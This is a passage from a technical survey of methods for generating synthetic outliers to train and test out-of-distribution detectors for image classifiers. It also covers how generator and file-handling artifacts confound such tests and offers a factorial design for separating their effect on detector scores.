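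$$\mathcal{N}(v;\, \mu_c, \Sigma) < \varepsilon$$

The classifier's last layer turns each virtual outlier into logits, and an extra loss trains the network to separate the energy of these outliers from that of real in-distribution features. Lowering the threshold $\varepsilon$ restricts the outliers to vectors further from the class.

VOS never renders these vectors as images, so they have no compression marks, resizing noise or other pixel artifacts. But nobody can look at them to check what they represent, and a vector far from every class may correspond to no possible image. They also enter the network near its end, so they cannot test a detector that uses pixels or early layers. Another weakness is that VOS assumes a normal distribution, which Sun and colleagues found did not hold on their networks. A successor, NPOS, avoids this assumption by using nearest-neighbour distance to find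 sparse regions.

### Diffusion from a perturbed class embedding

*Dream the Impossible* (Du, Sun and colleagues, 2023) extends sampling in feature space to the generation of images. Its method, Dream-OOD, uses Stable Diffusion, a model trained on about 5 billion image-caption pairs. Stable Diffusion's text encoder converts a prompt such as "A high-quality photo of a hen" into vectors called embeddings, which guide the removal of noise. An image just outside the class "hen" is hard to describe in words, so Dream-OOD replaces the embedding of "hen" with one that doesn't correspond to any word.

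1. It trains an image encoder whose output $z$, scaled to length 1, lies close to the text embedding $\mathcal{T}(y)$ of the image's class. The text encoder stays fixed, and the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log \frac{\exp(\mathcal{T}(y)^\top z / t)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(\mathcal{T}(y_j)^\top z / t)}\right]$$

   with a temperature $t$ of 0.1. Each class then forms a compact cluster around its name.

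2. For every training image it computes the distance to the $k$-th nearest neighbour among the other embeddings. A large distance marks an image at the edge of the data, and Dream-OOD uses such images as anchors.

3. Around each anchor $z_i$ it draws several random vectors $v \sim \mathcal{N}(z_i, \sigma^2 I)$ and keeps the one furthest from the training data.

4. It scales the chosen vector to the length of the original word embedding, puts it in the place of "hen" in the prompt, and lets Stable Diffusion generate the image.

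Du and colleagues made 1,000 images per class in this way, or 100,000 for a set of 100 classes. The variance $\sigma^2$ controls how novel the images are, and their realism comes entirely from Stable Diffusion. As $\sigma^2$ rises, images generated from the jellyfish or ladybug class look less and less like those animals, and at 0.2 they are far-OOD.

One simpler method is to average the embeddings of two class names, but this often produced images that were still in-distribution. Another is to generate images from the names of classes outside the known set. This gives direct control over content, but it requires a list of novel classes, and the images cover only the classes on that list.

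Doorenbos, Sznitman and Márquez-Neila (2024), in *Non-Linear Outlier Synthesis for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, identify a weakness in the first step. Nothing guarantees that the trained encoder and Stable Diffusion agree on where a class ends. A vector that counts as an outlier for the encoder may still produce a perfectly normal hen, and one that counts as ID may not. Their method, NCIS, finds the embedding of each training image with the diffusion model itself. It starts from the embedding of the class name and adjusts it so that the model gets better at removing noise from this particular image:

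$$e = \arg\min_e \; \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon} \big\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(\hat{x}_t, t, e) \big\rVert^2$$

Here $\hat{x}_t$ is the image with noise $\epsilon$ added, and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the model's estimate of that noise. Three adjustment steps are enough to stay close to the class name, but the process still took around 13 hours on eight A100 processors for CIFAR-100.

NCIS also replaces the round cloud around each anchor with a shape that can bend. Suppose the embeddings of a class lie along the parabola $e_2 = e_1^2$. The quantity $e_2 - e_1^2$ is zero for every member of the class and non-zero off the curve. A neural network learns such quantities, called invariants, for each class. It maps $(e_1, e_2)$ to new coordinates, here $(e_1,\, e_2 - e_1^2)$, in which the class is flat and a normal distribution fits it well. The network must preserve volume, because otherwise it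 could make every invariant nearly zero by shrinking the whole space. NCIS picks an unlikely point in the flat coordinates, such as $(2,\, 0.5)$, and maps it back to $(2,\, 4.5)$, just off the curve. A parameter $\lambda$, added to the variance in every direction, sets how far off the curve the samples lie. The results included a boot with a leopard print in place of a leopard and a hamster made of green clay.

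*BOOD* (Liao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) keeps Dream-OOD's encoder but chooses and moves the embeddings differently. It shifts each training embedding in small steps in the direction that most increases the classification loss, and counts the steps until the predicted class changes. It then takes the 5% of embeddings that need the fewest steps, pushes them across the decision boundary, and moves them $c$ further steps before generating images from them.

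However, a decision boundary between cat and dog separates two known classes, so a cat embedding that crosses it may become a dog embedding. Liao and colleagues observed that with too many extra steps the embedding can enter another ID region, and with too few it may not leave its own. Two extra steps worked best in their experiments. The method depends on a gap between the classes wide enough for the embedding to land in, but it doesn't check whether that gap exists.

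All three methods inherit limits from Stable Diffusion. Doorenbos and colleagues note that its fixed image decoder cannot produce realistic outliers for fields such as medical imaging. The decoder may also leave traces that become a shortcut in training. For CIFAR, the large outputs must be shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, which brings back the resizing problem of natural outlier sets. Doorenbos and colleagues found that detection dropped sharply when the generated images and the test images were resized with different interpolation methods.

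### Diffusion guided by a detector

In *GOOD*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) criticise perturbing embeddings because a small change to the vector can change the image greatly and unpredictably. Perturbation also mostly alters an image's meaning and rarely its style. GOOD does not change the prompt and instead intervenes while the image is being generated.

At step $t$ a diffusion model holds a noisy image $x_t$ and can estimate the finished image $x_{0|t}$. GOOD gives this estimate to an ordinary ID classifier, computes an OOD score $S$, and nudges the next image in the direction that raises it:

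$$x_{t-1} = \text{Sample}(x_t, x_{0|t}, t) + \frac{\rho_t}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}} \nabla_{x_t} S(x_{0|t}) + \mu_t \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_{t-1}}\, \nabla_{x_{0|t}} S(x_{0|t})$$

"Sample" is the model's normal step, and the factors with $\alpha$ come from its noise schedule. The $\rho$ term backpropagates the score through the diffusion model to the noisy image, while the $\mu$ term acts on the estimated final image. $S$ is either the energy score or the nearest-neighbour distance in feature space. A prompt with the name of a known class keeps the starting point near the ID data.

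The step sizes $\rho$ and $\mu$ control novelty, and $\rho$ has the stronger effect. As both rise from 0.1 to 5, the images change more in style and meaning. Gao and colleagues found no single best setting, because weak guidance produces images that still look ID and strong guidance produces outliers that are too easy to detect. They combine 25 settings to get a range of difficulty.

GOOD covers more kinds of change than the embedding methods do, but some of these changes don't make an image OOD by the usual definition. For example, a hen in the style of a woodcut still belongs to the hen class. Heat maps show that the guidance often acts on features such as the comb, feathers and claws, distorting them but leaving the overall shape intact. It is debatable whether a hen distorted in this way belongs to a novel class.

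The choice of $S$ also matters for testing. Images made to have a high energy will be easy for the energy detector, so a test on them favours that detector over others. FIG has the opposite problem, because its samples are hard for MSP by design.

### Editing a photograph

Another approach is to take an ID photograph and try to change only what determines its class. If this works, the background, lighting and camera noise stay the same, and the outlier differs from the ID data mainly in meaning.

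*Synthesizing Near-Boundary OOD Samples for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) presents SynOOD, which gives a photograph to a language model that can read images and asks it to list everything in the picture except the main object. For a picture of a panda, the list might contain bamboo, a tourist, a leaf and a railing. These words become the prompt for an in-painting model, a diffusion model that redraws parts of a picture. In-painting normally needs a mask that marks the region to redraw, but SynOOD lets the model change the whole image. It adds noise at a strength of 0.6, where 1 would discard the original, so the layout survives while the panda can turn into bamboo.

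SynOOD then scores the result with a standard classifier, uses the gradient of an energy-based loss to adjust the initial noise, and redraws the image. It does this three times. The printed loss is $m_{out} - \tau \log \sum_c e^{g_c(x)/\tau}$, where $g_c$ are the classifier's logits, $\tau$ is a temperature and $m_{out}$ is a constant. This loss falls as the image looks more like a known class, so either the sign is a misprint or the gradient pulls an image that has changed too much back towards the boundary.

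The list of background objects is the main source of novelty here. The method can fail if part of the panda survives the redrawing, which may happen without a mask. It can also fail if a background object belongs to one of ImageNet's thousand known classes, which is the incidental contamination that Bitterwolf and colleagues found in natural sets.

SONA (Yoon and colleagues, 2025) also works from ID photographs and separates the regions that determine the class from "nuisance" regions such as the background. Its guidance pushes the class regions away from their original meaning and preserves the rest to a chosen degree. Of these methods, SONA comes closest to a pure semantic shift. However, only the edited image has passed through a diffusion model, so its low-level statistics are unlikely to match those of the ID photograph exactly.

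### When a supposed outlier shows a known class

Every method above can produce an image that still shows a known class, an error called mistaken generation. In a test set, these images limit AUROC and FPR95 in the same way as the dogs and cats in Tiny ImageNet. They also harm training, because the loss trains the classifier to be uncertain about a dog in one image and certain about a dog in another.

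The outlier exposure loss shows how much. Suppose that the network cannot tell mistaken dogs from real ones, and let $r$ be how common such images are among the outliers relative to the ID data. The probability of the correct class that minimises the loss is then

$$p^* = \frac{1 + \lambda r / K}{1 + \lambda r}$$

The same rate of mistaken outliers does far more damage when the mistakes are concentrated in one class. Suppose $\lambda = 0.5$, there are ten classes, and one outlier in ten is mistaken. If the mistaken images are spread evenly over the known classes, then $r = 0.1$ and the best probability is 0.96 instead of 1. If they are all dogs, then $r = 1$ for that class and the best probability for a real dog falls to 0.70.

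The network may be able to distinguish real dogs from generated ones by the artifacts in the generated images. Mistakenly generating ID content as outliers therefore probably encourages the network to rely on such shortcuts, since content no longer separates the outliers from the ID data.

Liao and colleagues generated images directly from the CIFAR-100 embeddings nearest to a decision boundary, without first moving them across it. These embeddings were ID, so most of the images presumably showed known classes. A detector trained on these images as outliers reached an average AUROC of 7.83% on natural outliers, far below chance. It ranked an ID image as more anomalous than a natural outlier about 92% of the time.

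Most methods move further from the data to reduce the number of generated outliers that are actually in-distribution (ID). Dream-OOD keeps the most distant candidate and BOOD takes extra steps, but both lose near-OOD images this way. Zhao and colleagues accept some ID samples among their outliers. They argue that the classification loss on real images dominates, and that if every generated sample were ID, their objective would become a known technique for discouraging overconfidence.

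*Out-of-Distribution Detection Learning with Unreliable Out-of-Distribution Sources* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents ATOL, which avoids the contradiction by changing the task. ATOL divides the generator's input space into dense regions, one for each known class, and the space outside them. Images generated from the dense regions serve as "auxiliary ID" data, and the others serve as "auxiliary OOD" data. A distance-preserving constraint on the generator makes inputs that are far apart produce different images. The classifier learns to separate the two generated groups, regardless of what the images show. Another loss brings the features of auxiliary ID images close to those of real images assigned to the same class, so that what the classifier learns also applies to real data.

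If an auxiliary outlier looks like a dog, the classifier contrasts it with other generated images, which conflicts much less with what it learns from real dogs. The auxiliary outliers and the images they are contrasted with come from the same generator, so the classifier also cannot separate them by a trace that the generator leaves in all its images. The design's weakness is that if the alignment between generated and real features fails, the classifier may learn a distinction that holds only among generated images.

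The table compares the methods on three risks, judged from how each algorithm works. "Boundary GAN" is the 2018 method with the joint objective, and "Near-OOD GAN" is Mukhoti and colleagues' method.

| Method | Wrong semantics | Narrow coverage | Visible artifacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary GAN | High: an uncertain image may show a known class | High: mode collapse, and only the edge of the data | High: GAN traces |
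| Near-OOD GAN | Medium: networks may disagree about malformed objects | High: mode collapse, and only images close to the ID data | Medium: LPIPS limits visible differences, but GAN traces can remain |
| FIG | Medium: some samples may be ID, many show no object | High: specific to one classifier | Very high: often close to noise |
| VOS | Unknown: nobody can inspect the vectors | Medium: depends on a normal distribution | None: no pixels |
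| Dream-OOD | Medium: the encoder and the diffusion model may disagree | Medium: mostly changes of meaning near known classes | Medium: decoder traces and resizing |
| NCIS | Lower: it finds class regions with the diffusion model itself | Medium: variations on known classes | Medium: decoder traces and resizing |
| BOOD | High: a step too far may reach another known class | High: only the gaps between known classes | Medium: decoder traces and resizing |
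| GOOD | High: a change of style can leave the class intact | Lower: varies both meaning and style | Medium to high: strong guidance distorts images |
| SynOOD | Medium: the subject may survive, or a background object may be a known class | Medium: limited to objects found near known classes | Lower: keeps the layout, but the model redraws the image |
| SONA | Medium: the edit may not remove the class | Medium: limited to the settings of ID photographs | Lower: preserves the background, with some diffusion traces |

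## Finding the artifacts in generated images

A generated image of an apple may look like a photograph to a person and still be easy for a neural network to recognise as generated. Researchers build forensic classifiers to separate generated images from real ones. Their work shows which traces of the generator an outlier set from a GAN or a diffusion model is likely to contain in addition to its novel classes.

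### Where the traces come from

Most image generators start from a small grid of numbers and enlarge it in several steps. One common enlarging layer, the transposed convolution, inserts zeros between the values and then fills the gaps with a learned filter. With the zeros inserted, a row of ones becomes 1, 0, 1, 0. A filter that adds half of each neighbour to every value restores 1, 1, 1, 1. If the learned filter adds 0.45 of each neighbour instead, the result is 1, 0.9, 1, 0.9. In an image, this alternation appears as a faint checkerboard. In the image's frequency spectrum, which records how strong a pattern is at each rate of repetition, it appears as a peak at the highest frequency. *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift* (Thakur, Li and Stamp, 2026) describes such peaks in GAN images and weaker ones in images from diffusion models.

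Stable Diffusion's decoder is another source of traces. The model removes noise from a compressed version of the image, and the decoder then expands the result into pixels. *Synthetic Image Detection with CLIP* (Willi, Mathys and Graber, 2026) cites an earlier experiment that passed real photographs through an autoencoder, which compresses an image and decodes it again. The photographs picked up artificial fingerprints, and forensic networks trained from scratch failed on them. A decoder can therefore leave traces regardless of what the image shows.

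However, generators that share a decoder can still differ in how easy they are to recognise. Two recent models, Kandinsky 5 and Z-Image-Turbo, use the same autoencoder as FLUX.1-dev, but in *REALIS*, Gushchin, Abud and colleagues (2026) found that forensic classifiers did worse on both than on FLUX.1-dev. The models differ in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't show which part of the system is responsible.

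Noise is a third place to look. Generators learn it poorly because people hardly notice it. Forensic researchers isolate it by subtracting a denoised copy $F(I)$ from the image $I$, leaving the residual $R = I - F(I)$. According to a review by Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), *Fully AI-Generated Image Detection*, noise in photographs is fairly even in strength across the picture, while noise in generated images tends to grow with texture complexity. The review also reports that the residuals of a diffusion model trained on faces had spectral artifacts that could vanish when the same architecture was trained on a broader dataset, so knowing the architecture is not enough to predict the traces.

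Pilavcı, Mallet and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution AI-Generated Image Detection with Zero-Phase Deconvolution for Residual Whitening*, measured how much of the noise pattern is specific to a single generator. ("Out-of-distribution" in their title refers to unseen generators, not to novel classes.) They computed the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of small patches of the residual and multiplied the patches by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$, which removes the correlations between neighbouring pixels. They trained a classifier on 600 photographs and 600 images from one of nine diffusion models, and tested it on the other eight. Using residuals instead of the original pixels raised average accuracy on unseen generators by 3.7 points, and removing the correlations raised it by 12.6. Much of what the classifier had learned from the original pixels was evidently specific to one generator. Adobe Firefly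 and Glide still differed from the other models after the correction. Firefly images have many periodic peaks in their spectrum, and Glide images have few.

Generated images also differ from photographs in composition and style. Willi and colleagues had a language model describe real photographs and gave the descriptions to four diffusion models to produce counterparts with similar content. They used CLIP, a model that places images and texts in a common space, to compare the photographs with their counterparts on 168 pairs of opposite descriptions, such as "sharp detail" and "blurry detail". The counterparts had cleaner low-light rendering (by 0.90 standard deviations of the change from photograph to counterpart) and cleaner framing (0.83). They looked less like instant film (0.71) or documentary photographs (0.69). Dream-OOD's prompt, "A high-quality photo of a hen", probably pushes its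 images further in this direction.

The final image size affects which of these traces matter. Suppose we shrink a 512-pixel image to 32 pixels for use with CIFAR-10. The finest pattern a 32-pixel image can hold repeats every 2 pixels, which corresponds to 32 pixels in the original. An anti-aliasing filter will therefore remove a checkerboard that repeats every 2 or 8 pixels in the original, but not the framing or the lighting. A GAN that generates 32-pixel images directly keeps its checkerboard.

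### Traces of file handling

Some differences between generated and natural images are unrelated to the generator. Photographs in research collections are often JPEG files, while researchers usually save generated images in lossless formats. *GenImage*, a large collection for training forensic classifiers, has this difference in compression and also a difference in image size. Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024) showed in *Fake or JPEG?* that classifiers trained on it learn both cues. Removing these cues improved the performance of two standard networks on unseen generators by more than 11 percentage points.

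DIRE, a well-known forensic method, had the same problem. It reconstructs an image with a diffusion model and examines the reconstruction error. Its results first appeared robust, but Xu and colleagues report that it relied heavily on the photographs being stored as JPEGs and the generated images being stored losslessly. This bias survived reconstruction and reached the classifier's features. *Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Images* (2024) therefore reports results separately for compressed and uncompressed real images.

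Someone building an outlier set for an ImageNet classifier can easily repeat this mistake by using JPEG photographs as ID data and lossless files from a diffusion model as outliers. Xu and colleagues describe estimating the JPEG quality of the photographs and compressing the generated images once at that quality. This is better than compressing both sets in the same way, which doesn't solve the problem because the photographs are then compressed twice and the generated images only once.

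### How badly the cues transfer

Willi and colleagues trained the same two kinds of forensic classifier on different collections: a linear classifier on CLIP's features and a convolutional network. SynthCLIC is their set of photographs and diffusion-generated counterparts, SynthBuster+ is another diffusion set that shares some of its generators, and CNNSpot consists mostly of GAN images. The table gives mean average precision in percent. Guessing yields about 50 when the two classes are equally large.

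| Forensic classifier | Training set | SynthCLIC | SynthBuster+ | CNNSpot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, on CLIP features | SynthCLIC | 92 | 79 | 42 |
| Linear, on CLIP features | CNNSpot | 52 | 50 | 96 |
| Convolutional network | SynthCLIC | 98 | 80 | 49 |
| Convolutional network | CNNSpot | 49 | 52 | 94 |
| CommunityForensics | 4,803 generators | 87 | 91 | 97 |

Cues learned on either SynthCLIC or the GAN images of CNNSpot work no better than chance on the other dataset, and sometimes worse. In a separate analysis, the CLIP classifier trained on SynthCLIC reached an AUROC of 9.4% on CNNSpot, meaning that it usually rated a real photograph as more likely to be generated than a GAN image. This happens because the classifier trained on diffusion images gives more weight to photographic style, while the one trained on GAN images gives more weight to processing faults. A flawed GAN image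 does not look polished, so the classifier trained on diffusion images tends to rate it as real.

Training on thousands of generators helps a great deal, as the last row shows. But most methods for generating outliers use a single generator.

Gushchin and colleagues tested transfer on a larger scale with REALIS, a dataset of 1.43 million images, including generated ones from 42 models. The prompts come from real photographs, and real and generated images pass through the same filters for size, quality and content, so subject matter does little to distinguish them. On the hardest part of the dataset, after processing such as blur and repeated compression, the best existing conventional classifier reached an AUROC of 55.0%, and the best one they fine-tuned on REALIS reached 75.2%. The classifier RINE scored 97.34% on GenImage but only 54.7% on the hardest REALIS images before processing and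 44.3% after it.

Across seven openly available models, average AUROC varied by about 31 points between generators but only about 5 points between content categories. Similarity to the training data did not fully explain the differences between generators. Playground v2.5 was not in the training data, yet it was easier to recognise than several generators that were.

Thakur and colleagues trained five networks on art from older diffusion models and tested them on Stable Diffusion 3.5. The networks labelled many of the new images as human work but seldom labelled human work as generated. This direction of error is especially relevant to outliers. A possible explanation, from Xu and colleagues, is that a classifier that has learned the marks of particular generators may treat everything without those marks as real.

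An OOD detector trained on generated outliers can fail in the same way. If it learns to flag a decoder trace, it may accept natural outliers, which have none. Testing on images from a second generator can reveal this problem but can't rule it out, since two diffusion models may share a trace that natural outliers lack. Both classifiers trained on SynthCLIC did much better on SynthBuster+, the other diffusion set, than on GAN images, which may reflect such shared traces. But the CLIP classifier trained on SynthBuster+ showed the opposite pattern, scoring 61% on SynthCLIC and 67% on the GAN images in CNNSpot.

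### When real and generated images do not overlap

The theory of training on generated data explains why a model can succeed on generated images and fail on real ones. In *When Does Training on synthetic data provably work?*, Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026) consider a two-label classifier. Real images follow a distribution $P$ and generated images follow a distribution $Q$, but each image has the same correct label under both.

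If $Q$ covers everything that occurs under $P$, training on generated images works. Let $C$ be the largest ratio between the density of real images and that of generated images. Let $\hat{y}$ be the trained classifier, $\hat{p}$ its label probabilities, $p$ the true ones and $y^*$ the best possible classifier. Their proof gives

$$\text{err}_P(\hat{y}) - \text{err}_P(y^*) \le \sqrt{2C \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q}\big[KL(p(\cdot|x) \,\|\, \hat{p}(\cdot|x))\big]}$$

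The expectation on the right shrinks as the classifier is trained on more generated images, provided the network can represent the true probabilities. If some kind of image is ten times rarer among the generated images than among the real ones, $C$ is at least 10 and the bound is at least $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.2$ times as large as with perfect coverage.

If part of $P$ lies outside $Q$, there is no such guarantee. A flexible classifier can give the right answer on every generated image and the wrong answer on every real image in the uncovered part. When the two distributions do not overlap at all, there can be a classifier within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible error on generated images for which

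$$\text{err}_P(\hat{y}) \ge 1 - \text{err}_P(y^*) - \varepsilon$$

If artifacts make it possible to classify generated images perfectly, a classifier that relies on them has an error of nearly 100% on real images. More generated data does not help, because no test on generated images can distinguish this classifier from one that also works on real images.

Visual similarity doesn't help either. Suppose that the top-left pixel has an even value in every photograph and an odd value in every generated image, and that the images are otherwise the same. A classifier could still use that pixel to label every generated image correctly and every photograph incorrectly.

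Ruling this out requires a limit on how fast the classifier's output changes as the image changes. If its logit is 2 at some generated image and can change by at most 4 per unit of distance, its prediction stays the same within a distance of 0.5. Odunlami and colleagues prove that the excess error is then at most the probability that a real image falls outside all such neighbourhoods, provided the correct label also changes slowly. Small changes in the pixels can greatly change the output of ordinary image networks, so this guarantee is probably weak for them.

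The experiment tested whether the problem occurs with real generators, using 10,400 ImageNet photographs from eight classes, four of big cats and four of bears. A vision-language model captioned each photograph, and the captions became prompts for FLUX.2 [dev], Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, Qwen-Image and HunyuanImage 3.0. The first three models recreated the whole set and HunyuanImage 3.0 recreated 1,000 images, for a total of 32,200 generated images.

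They then trained a classifier on generated images with correct labels and photographs with reversed labels. It misclassified as few as 0.5% of generated images but 99.25% of real ones. If the two kinds of image overlapped much, the correct and reversed labels would conflict, and no classifier could fit both. A separate network trained to tell real from generated images within each class was almost always right. Both results suggest that the supports of the two distributions, the regions where their images occur, are largely separate.

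It is less certain how much of this separation comes from the generators. ImageNet photographs are JPEG files, and Odunlami and colleagues describe no step that equalises compression or original size, so the reversed-label classifier could have used either cue. Either way, the risk is the same for someone who trains on such images without equalising compression and size.

The reversed-label classifier is a deliberate worst case, and they consider it very unlikely to arise in normal training. They also trained 90 networks from 14 families on generated images alone and measured their errors on both generated images and photographs. For each of the four generators, networks with lower error on generated images also tended to have lower error on photographs. The squared correlation $r^2$ was highest for Qwen-Image, at 0.92. They attribute this correlation to the tendency of neural networks to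 learn features that also work outside their training data, since the supports of the two kinds of image appear to be separate.

The correlation is stronger evidence that networks rank similarly on generated images and photographs than that they score similarly. If every network's error rate were 20 points higher on photographs than on generated images, $r^2$ would still be 1. The experiment also uses images of known classes, so it doesn't show that OOD detectors would rank in the same order on generated and natural outliers. Smaller simulations with two-dimensional synthetic data give another reason for caution. At a certain distance between the synthetic and real data, some training runs had the lowest possible error on the real data and others did no better than guessing. A run's success on the synthetic data did not show whether it had failed on the real data.

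### A check for generator traces

Comparing ID photographs directly with generated outliers can't isolate the artifacts, because the two sets also differ in class. The check below avoids this problem by first looking for the artifacts in known classes.

1. Generate images of the known classes with the same model, prompt style and settings as the outliers. Captions from ID photographs, which both Willi and Odunlami and their colleagues used, keep the content similar. For a method such as GOOD, which changes the generation process itself, a plain run of the diffusion model leaves out any trace of the guidance.

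2. Train a forensic classifier on these images and the ID photographs. Keep each photograph and its generated versions in the same split, as Gushchin and colleagues do, so that the test contains no familiar scenes. Measure the accuracy within each class and average the results. If the content matches well, accuracy far above 50% points to the generator or to file handling.

3. Apply the classifier without further training to generated and natural outliers. The percentages in this table are invented.

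| Generated outliers labelled "generated" | Natural outliers labelled "generated" | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | The trace carries over to novel classes, and natural outliers lack it |
| 95% | 80% | Both outlier sets share something that ID photographs lack, such as resizing |
| 40% | 5% | The trace depends on the content or on settings that differ between the generated sets |

4. Compare frequency spectra. Compute the residual $R_n$ of each of $N$ images, take its Fourier transform $\mathcal{F}$ and average the squared magnitudes:

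$$\bar{P}(u,v) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \big| \mathcal{F}(R_n)(u,v) \big|^2$$

In a 32-pixel image, a pattern that alternates from one pixel to the next gives a spectral peak at 16 cycles per image, which suggests upsampling. The edges of 8-pixel JPEG blocks give peaks at 4 cycles and its multiples. A new subject can change the spectrum too, so it helps to compare generated images of known classes with real images of the same classes.

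5. Equalise size and format. Resize both sides as for a natural reference set, and match the compression history as described above.

6. Train a new forensic classifier and repeat the steps. The old one may depend on a cue that is now gone and miss those that remain. If accuracy falls from 99% to 65%, handling was the main difference. If it stays at 99%, the generator or its style is the more likely cause, and passing ID photographs through its autoencoder will show whether the decoder alone is enough to trigger the classifier.

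Both a convolutional network and a classifier on CLIP features are worth using for this check, because they fail in different cases. Even if both have accuracy near 50%, the images may still contain artifacts that neither detects.

### Why a separable artifact is not yet a shortcut

A forensic classifier trained to find a trace may succeed even if an OOD detector ignores that trace. Willi and colleagues separated real from generated images with an AUROC of 83.4% using 168 descriptions, compared with 92.1% using the full set of CLIP features. They make a similar distinction, stressing that their result measures what the descriptions can predict, not what the full classifier uses.

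Whether an artifact changes the OOD score depends on the detector. Suppose a CIFAR-10 network has two features, one for the object and one for a faint grid. The grid feature averages 0 in ID images, with a variance of 0.01, and is 1 in generated images. If the last layer gives the grid a weight of zero, the grid doesn't change the logits, so MSP and energy don't change either. The Mahalanobis score uses the features directly. If the two features are uncorrelated, the grid adds $1^2/0.01 = 100$ to the squared distance, and the detector may flag a generated image of a dog, which is a CIFAR-10 class, as readily as one of an apple.

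For a detector that is already trained, the artifact matters only if it changes the score. Outlier exposure is riskier because using any cue that separates the two sets lowers its loss, so the network can learn to rely on the grid artifact during training. Even then, the network may learn mostly from content, as the 90 ordinary networks apparently did. Testing this requires changing the artifact while keeping the content the same, and checking whether the score changes.

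## Measuring how artifacts change detection scores

A researcher can measure how much of a generated outlier's detector score comes from its new class, and how much from the generator, by changing one and keeping the other fixed. With CIFAR-10 as ID data, this requires four groups of images.

| | Known class | Novel class |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph | CIFAR-10 test images, such as dogs | Natural outliers, such as apples |
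| Generated image | Generated dogs | Generated apples |

Statisticians call this a two-by-two factorial design. It is a standard control in fields such as medicine, where a trial may give patients drug A, drug B, both or neither. Here the two factors are whether an input belongs to a new class and whether a generator produced it.

### Splitting the score gap

Let $m$ be the mean detector score of a group, with R for real, G for generated, K for known and N for novel. The usual test on generated outliers measures the gap between generated novel images and real known ones. This gap is the sum of three parts:

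$$m_{GN} - m_{RK} = \underbrace{(m_{RN} - m_{RK})}_{\text{novelty effect}} + \underbrace{(m_{GK} - m_{RK})}_{\text{generator effect}} + \underbrace{(m_{GN} - m_{GK} - m_{RN} + m_{RK})}_{\text{interaction}}$$

A test on natural outliers would measure the novelty effect. The generator effect is the change in score when a generated dog replaces a photographed one. The interaction is how much more the generator adds to the scores of novel classes than to those of known ones. If the generator adds 1.5 to the scores of both dogs and apples, the interaction is zero.

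When the interaction is zero, there is a simple way to remove the generator effect, which is to compare generated apples with generated dogs. In this same-source comparison both groups come from the same generator, so whatever it adds to every image cancels:

$$m_{GN} - m_{GK} = \text{novelty effect} + \text{interaction}$$

The calculation depends on how well the groups are matched. The natural and generated outliers should show the same novel classes. If the natural outliers are apples and the generated ones are mountains, the difference between those classes will appear as an interaction. The generated dogs need the same model, settings and resizing as the generated apples.

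### A worked example

For illustration, suppose scores in every group are normally distributed with variance 1. Real known images have a mean score of 0, and natural novel images have a mean of 1. The generator adds 1.5 to the score of every image it produces, so generated known images have a mean of 1.5 and generated novel images 2.5.

For two such groups whose means differ by $d$, the AUROC and the FPR95 (with ID images as positives) are

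$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\big(d/\sqrt{2}\big), \qquad \text{FPR95} = \Phi(1.645 - d)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The number 1.645 is the threshold below which 95% of ID scores fall. The table also gives the results for a generator that subtracts 0.5 instead.

| Comparison | AUROC, generator adds 1.5 | FPR95 | AUROC, generator subtracts 0.5 | FPR95 |
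|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural novel against real known | 76.0% | 74% | 76.0% | 74% |
| Generated novel against real known | 96.1% | 20% | 63.8% | 87% |
| Generated known against real known | 85.6% | 56% | 36.2% | 98% |
| Generated novel against generated known | 76.0% | 74% | 76.0% | 74% |

With the generator that adds 1.5, the detector misses one in five generated outliers but about three in four natural ones, so testing only on generated outliers would overstate how well it detects natural ones. The 85.6% in the third row shows that the detector responds to more than novel classes, since it would score 50% there if it responded only to them.

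A generator that subtracts 0.5 from the detection score makes outliers that are harder to detect than natural ones. It can do this if its images are cleaner or more typical than photographs. So a low AUROC on generated outliers does not prove that they are good near-OOD data.

In both cases the same-source comparison recovers the natural AUROC of 76.0%. For FPR95, this works only if the threshold also comes from the generated known images. If the threshold comes from real photographs, the generator that adds 1.5 still gives an FPR95 of 20%.

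### When an interaction breaks the correction

Suppose now that the generator still adds 1.5 to known classes but a different amount to novel ones. The natural AUROC remains 76.0%.

| Added to novel classes | Interaction | Generated novel against real known | Same-source comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | +1 | 99.3% | 92.1% |
| 1.5 | 0 | 96.1% | 76.0% |
| 0.5 | −1 | 85.6% | 50.0% |
| 0 | −1.5 | 76.0% | 36.2% |

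In the last row, the generator affects only known classes, so the uncorrected test gives exactly the right answer and the correction introduces an error. In general, the error in the uncorrected gap is the generator effect plus the interaction, while the error in the same-source gap is the interaction alone. The correction therefore helps only when the interaction is smaller in magnitude than that sum.

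Some interactions arise because the score is bounded. With ten classes, the MSP score cannot exceed −0.1. Suppose its mean is −0.95 for real known images, −0.5 for natural novel images and −0.4 for generated known images. Adding the effects of novelty and generation would give generated novel images a mean of +0.05, which is impossible, so the interaction must be negative. Other interactions come from the images themselves. A generator trained on many dogs and few examples of a novel class may draw the novel class badly, which raises the score, or draw a dog instead, which lowers it.

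The size of the interaction also depends on the scale of the score. Suppose four images, one from each group, have scores of 0, 1, 1.5 and 2.5. Both gaps are 1, so the interaction is zero. If the detector's score is $e^S$ instead of $S$, the scores become 1, 2.72, 4.48 and 12.18. The natural gap is now 1.72 and the same-source gap is 7.70, although the ranking of the images, and therefore the AUROC, does not change. Comparing the two AUROC values as well as the means is safer.

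Comparing means can also miss a change in spread. If generated images vary less than photographs, and their scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 1, a same-source gap of 1 gives an AUROC of 92.1% instead of 76.0%. The correction then overstates detection by 16 points, even though the interaction in the means is zero. Histograms of the four groups show the difference in spread.

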